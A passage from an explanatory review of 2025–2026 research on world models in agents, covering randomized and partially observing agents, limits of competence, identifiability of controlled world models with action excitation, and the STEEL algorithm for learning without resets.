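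### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The observer now looks at which first action the agent is more likely to take. The failure rate must be below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two alternatives, and then pursues its choice as well as possible, succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, but the observer learns nothing about p from its choices. In the example with 100 tries and a failure rate of 0.2, the bound rises from 0.045 to 0.073.

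Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The observer can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a button works with probability 0.8, the probability of seven successes in a row is 0.21, of eight is 0.17, and of a single failure is 0.20. A perfect agent therefore prefers seven successes to one failure, but one failure to eight successes. From these two choices, the observer can infer that the button works with a probability between 0.797 and 0.812. With runs of up to n tries, the error in this estimate shrinks like log n/n, and the observer needs only about n such goals.

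The theorem for randomized agents also holds if the agent doesn't see the state, as long as the goals still refer to the true states. Since the goals have no deadline, the agent can move at random until it has taken action a in state s often enough. It doesn't need to know which state it is in or notice when it reaches the goal. It needs to know p only when it commits to one of the alternatives.

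Even when all states look the same, the theorem implies that a competent agent knows the transition probabilities. But its perceptions contain no information about them, so it couldn't have learned them, or become competent, by acting and observing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing these probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be the best way to return.

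### Where competence runs out

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that no realistic agent is equally good at everything. They prove that if a policy depends only on the goal and the current state and is not optimal, it exceeds any given failure rate below 1 at some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls compound, so an agent that does a subtask 99% as well as possible does 300 of them in a row only about 5% as well as possible. One therefore can't hold such an agent's failure rate fixed across all goals while using ever deeper goals to make the error arbitrarily small.

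Where the agent isn't competent, the observer can't infer the environment's dynamics from what the agent does. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the button works 30% of the time. In the observer's procedure, the agent switches at about k = 30, so the observer estimates 0.3. The observer can't tell from these choices whether the button works 30% of the time or the agent is mistaken. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, the procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is correct.

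Lu and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that, for every goal in some set, the agent's success probability is less than 1 − γ times the best possible. For any δ below γ, they construct another environment in which the same policy has a failure rate of at most δ on the same goals. In at least one transition probability, this environment differs from the true one by more than

(γ − δ) · P* / ((2 − δ)n),

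where P* is the best possible success probability. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 10 that a perfect agent would always reach, the difference is at least 0.021. The bound gets smaller for deeper goals, but it never reaches zero, so observing behaviour alone can't rule out a false model.

Their remedy is to check one transition at a time. The observer offers the agent a choice between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes in n tries. A perfect agent prefers r + 1 when p is above (r + 1)/(n + 1), so its choices place p in a narrow interval. The transition passes if its true probability lies in the interval that the agent's choices imply. The observer must already know the true probability, for instance from a simulator or separate measurements. The method shows where an agent's model is reliable, but it can't discover unknown dynamics.

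For n = 100, Lu and colleagues report a guaranteed error of 0.67 percentage points for transitions that pass, compared with 5.31 under the earlier bound. The improvement depends on a low failure rate δ, because their bound contains a term proportional to δ that doesn't shrink as n grows. With δ = 0.2, p = 0.8 and n = 200, their bound is looser than the earlier one, at 5.8 percentage points compared with 4.5.

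They also tested the check in a maze with 625 states. The agent consistently found nearly optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. Transitions that pass are bound to be more accurate, because the check compares the agent's choices with the true probabilities, but the maze results show that this accuracy matters for planning.

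### Learning the state and the dynamics together

None of these theorems explains how an agent gets a correct model from data. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes between models that learn regularities from passive observation, such as video, and models that predict how the environment responds to actions, as planning requires.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, ask when recorded interaction is enough to learn these responses. In their setting, the state z is a list of numbers, such as the position and speed of a robot arm. The learner doesn't see z but an observation x = g(z), such as a camera image. The function g is unknown and may distort the state, but it loses no information. The next state is

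z′ = Az + Ba + noise,

where a is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. States, actions and noise are all normally distributed, and the distribution of states doesn't change over time.

The learner trains an *encoder*, which turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a *predictor*, which uses that list and the action to predict the encoding of the next observation. If the encoder gave every observation the same encoding, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues require the encodings to follow a standard normal distribution.

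The *spectral condition* ensures that the best encoder recovers the state rather than some distortion of it. Suppose the state has two independent components, and that the current state and action explain 60% of the variance of one component at the next step and 50% of the variance of the other. The square of a component is harder to predict. For normally distributed variables, if the data explain 60% of a component's variance, they explain only 0.6², or 36%, of the variance of its square. Other distortions are no more predictable than that. Both true components therefore beat every distortion, and an encoder that minimises the prediction error uses only the true components. In general, the condition is

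λ_min > λ_max²,

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest shares of variance that the data explain in any direction. If the second share in the example were 30% instead of 50%, the condition would fail.

Even then, the learner recovers the state only up to a rotation or reflection. Rotating or reflecting a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged, and adjusting the predictor to match keeps the prediction error the same. The distances between states are still correct, and the ambiguity doesn't hinder planning if the agent passes its goal through the same encoder.

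### Action excitation

Even with a correct encoder, a predictor can be wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose a system's state is a single number z that follows z′ = 0.5z + 0.3a + noise, where a is the action, and the controller that produced the data always chose a = z. In the data, z′ is then always 0.8z plus noise, so the rules 0.8z, 0.8a and 0.5z + 0.3a all fit equally well. But if the controller chose a = 0 instead, they would predict averages of 0.8z, 0 and 0.5z, respectively.

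The effects of state and action can be separated only if the data have *action excitation*, which means that actions still vary in every direction when the state is held fixed. Zhang and colleagues measure it by ρ, the smallest variance of the actions in any direction, given the state. If ρ is above zero and the spectral condition holds, every encoder and predictor that together minimise the expected error recover the average next state for every state and action. This includes actions far from those the controller usually takes, but the result doesn't extend to the full probability distribution over next states.

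Action excitation corresponds to trying every action in every state of a finite MDP. A normally distributed action can take any value, so even slight variation around a habit eventually covers all actions near every state. An agent that has stopped trying some action has no excitation in that direction, even if it accurately predicts the results of its habits.

With limited data or imperfect training, how much the actions vary also matters. Suppose the controller chooses a = z plus a random term with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that ρ is 0.01. A predictor that uses the rule 0.8z then has an average squared error of 0.0009 relative to the true average next state. If the random term had a standard deviation of 1, the error would be 0.09, a hundred times as large. Zhang and colleagues prove that in general, some predictor with a small squared error on the recorded actions has an error 1/ρ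 times as large when actions have variance 1 in every direction. They don't prove that training will produce this predictor, but its error on the training data would be only slightly higher than a correct predictor's.

### Varied actions and habitual ones

Zhang and colleagues tested both conditions with two-dimensional states and four nonlinear distortions, such as a spiral. For each setting, they trained neural networks on 100,000 recorded steps, with five runs per distortion. To test the spectral condition, they kept the actions fully random, held the larger explained share at 0.6, and raised the smaller one from 0.1 to 0.6. The errors fell smoothly, with no jump at 0.36, where the condition begins to hold. So the condition is sufficient, but the learner can do fairly well without it.

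To test action excitation, they compared six policies that differed only in how much the actions depended on the state. The overall distribution of actions was the same for all six. At one extreme, the state completely determined the action, much like passively watching a controller that always reacts to a given state in the same way. At the other extreme, the actions were independent of the state.

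When the state determined the action, the networks predicted the results of the recorded actions accurately but made large errors for other actions. The encoders were accurate in all six cases, but the networks' errors shrank as the actions became more varied. Zhang and colleagues also had a planner use each network to choose among 210 six-step action sequences, and measured how far the chosen sequence ended from each of 180 reachable goals. The distance was largest with state-determined actions and almost zero when the actions were varied enough.

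### Learning without resets: STEEL

The spectral condition rules out environments with an unpredictable background. If a camera also records passers-by whose movements are almost random, some part of the state has an explained share close to zero. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP Using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) lets the agent leave such a background out of its model. The paper divides the environment into a small *controllable* part, which responds to actions deterministically, and background noise, which changes at random and is unaffected by the agent's actions. Each observation mixes the two but always contains enough information to identify the controllable state.

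The STEEL algorithm learns the controllable part from one continuous run, so nobody has to return the agent to a starting point. It works in the following steps.

1. The agent plans a sequence of actions that, from any state it knows, leads to a transition it hasn't yet tried.
2. It repeats this sequence over and over. The controllable part is finite and deterministic, so it must eventually go round in a cycle, and the same states come back at regular intervals.
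3. The agent works out the length of the cycle by training classifiers. If it has guessed the right length, a classifier can separate the observations from one point in the cycle from the others. If the guess is too long, both groups contain observations of the same state, and it is very unlikely that any classifier can separate them.
4. It compares the states in the cycle with those it already knows in the same way, adds the new states and transitions to its map, and plans another sequence.

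Each round adds at least one transition, so the map is complete after at most as many rounds as there are state-action pairs. The agent then revisits every state to collect more observations, and trains an encoder that recognises the states.

Background noise is a problem because observations made close together in time tend to contain similar noise. If a passer-by happens to be in view whenever the agent is in a certain state, the agent may take the passer-by for part of that state. STEEL therefore spaces out the samples of each state by at least the noise's *mixing time*, the time it takes for the noise to become nearly independent of its starting state. The number of steps STEEL needs grows at most linearly with the mixing time, apart from logarithmic factors, and polynomially with the number of controllable states. It doesn't depend on the number of background states, which can be infinite.

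Levine and colleagues tested STEEL on a combination lock with up to 40 states, where each correct action leads one state further and any wrong action leads back to the start. Each observation consisted of 512 bits, most of them noise. In all 20 runs with a fixed 40-state lock, STEEL learned the lock correctly in about 7.9 million steps. An agent that acts at random has about a 1 in 550 billion chance of getting from the first state to the last without a mistake. Random actions provide ample excitation in each state, but they rarely reach the states where it is needed.

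In a maze experiment, the agent saw nine copies of a 68-position maze at once, each with its own moving figure, and controlled only one of the figures. STEEL again succeeded in all 20 runs but needed about 41 million steps. Earlier methods took only about 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but they have no guarantee on how much data they need. Levine and colleagues attribute the gap partly to STEEL's cautious sample sizes and partly to the earlier methods' neural networks, which were biased towards focusing on a single maze.

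STEEL also needs known upper limits on the number of controllable states and on the mixing time, and every controllable state must be reachable from every other. Levine and colleagues argue that any algorithm needs this reachability and a known limit on the mixing time to learn such an environment without resets. The requirement of deterministic control is specific to their method and harder to meet in practice. If a robot's wheel slips once, the robot continues the loop from the wrong state, and the samples it collects from then on may be mislabeled.
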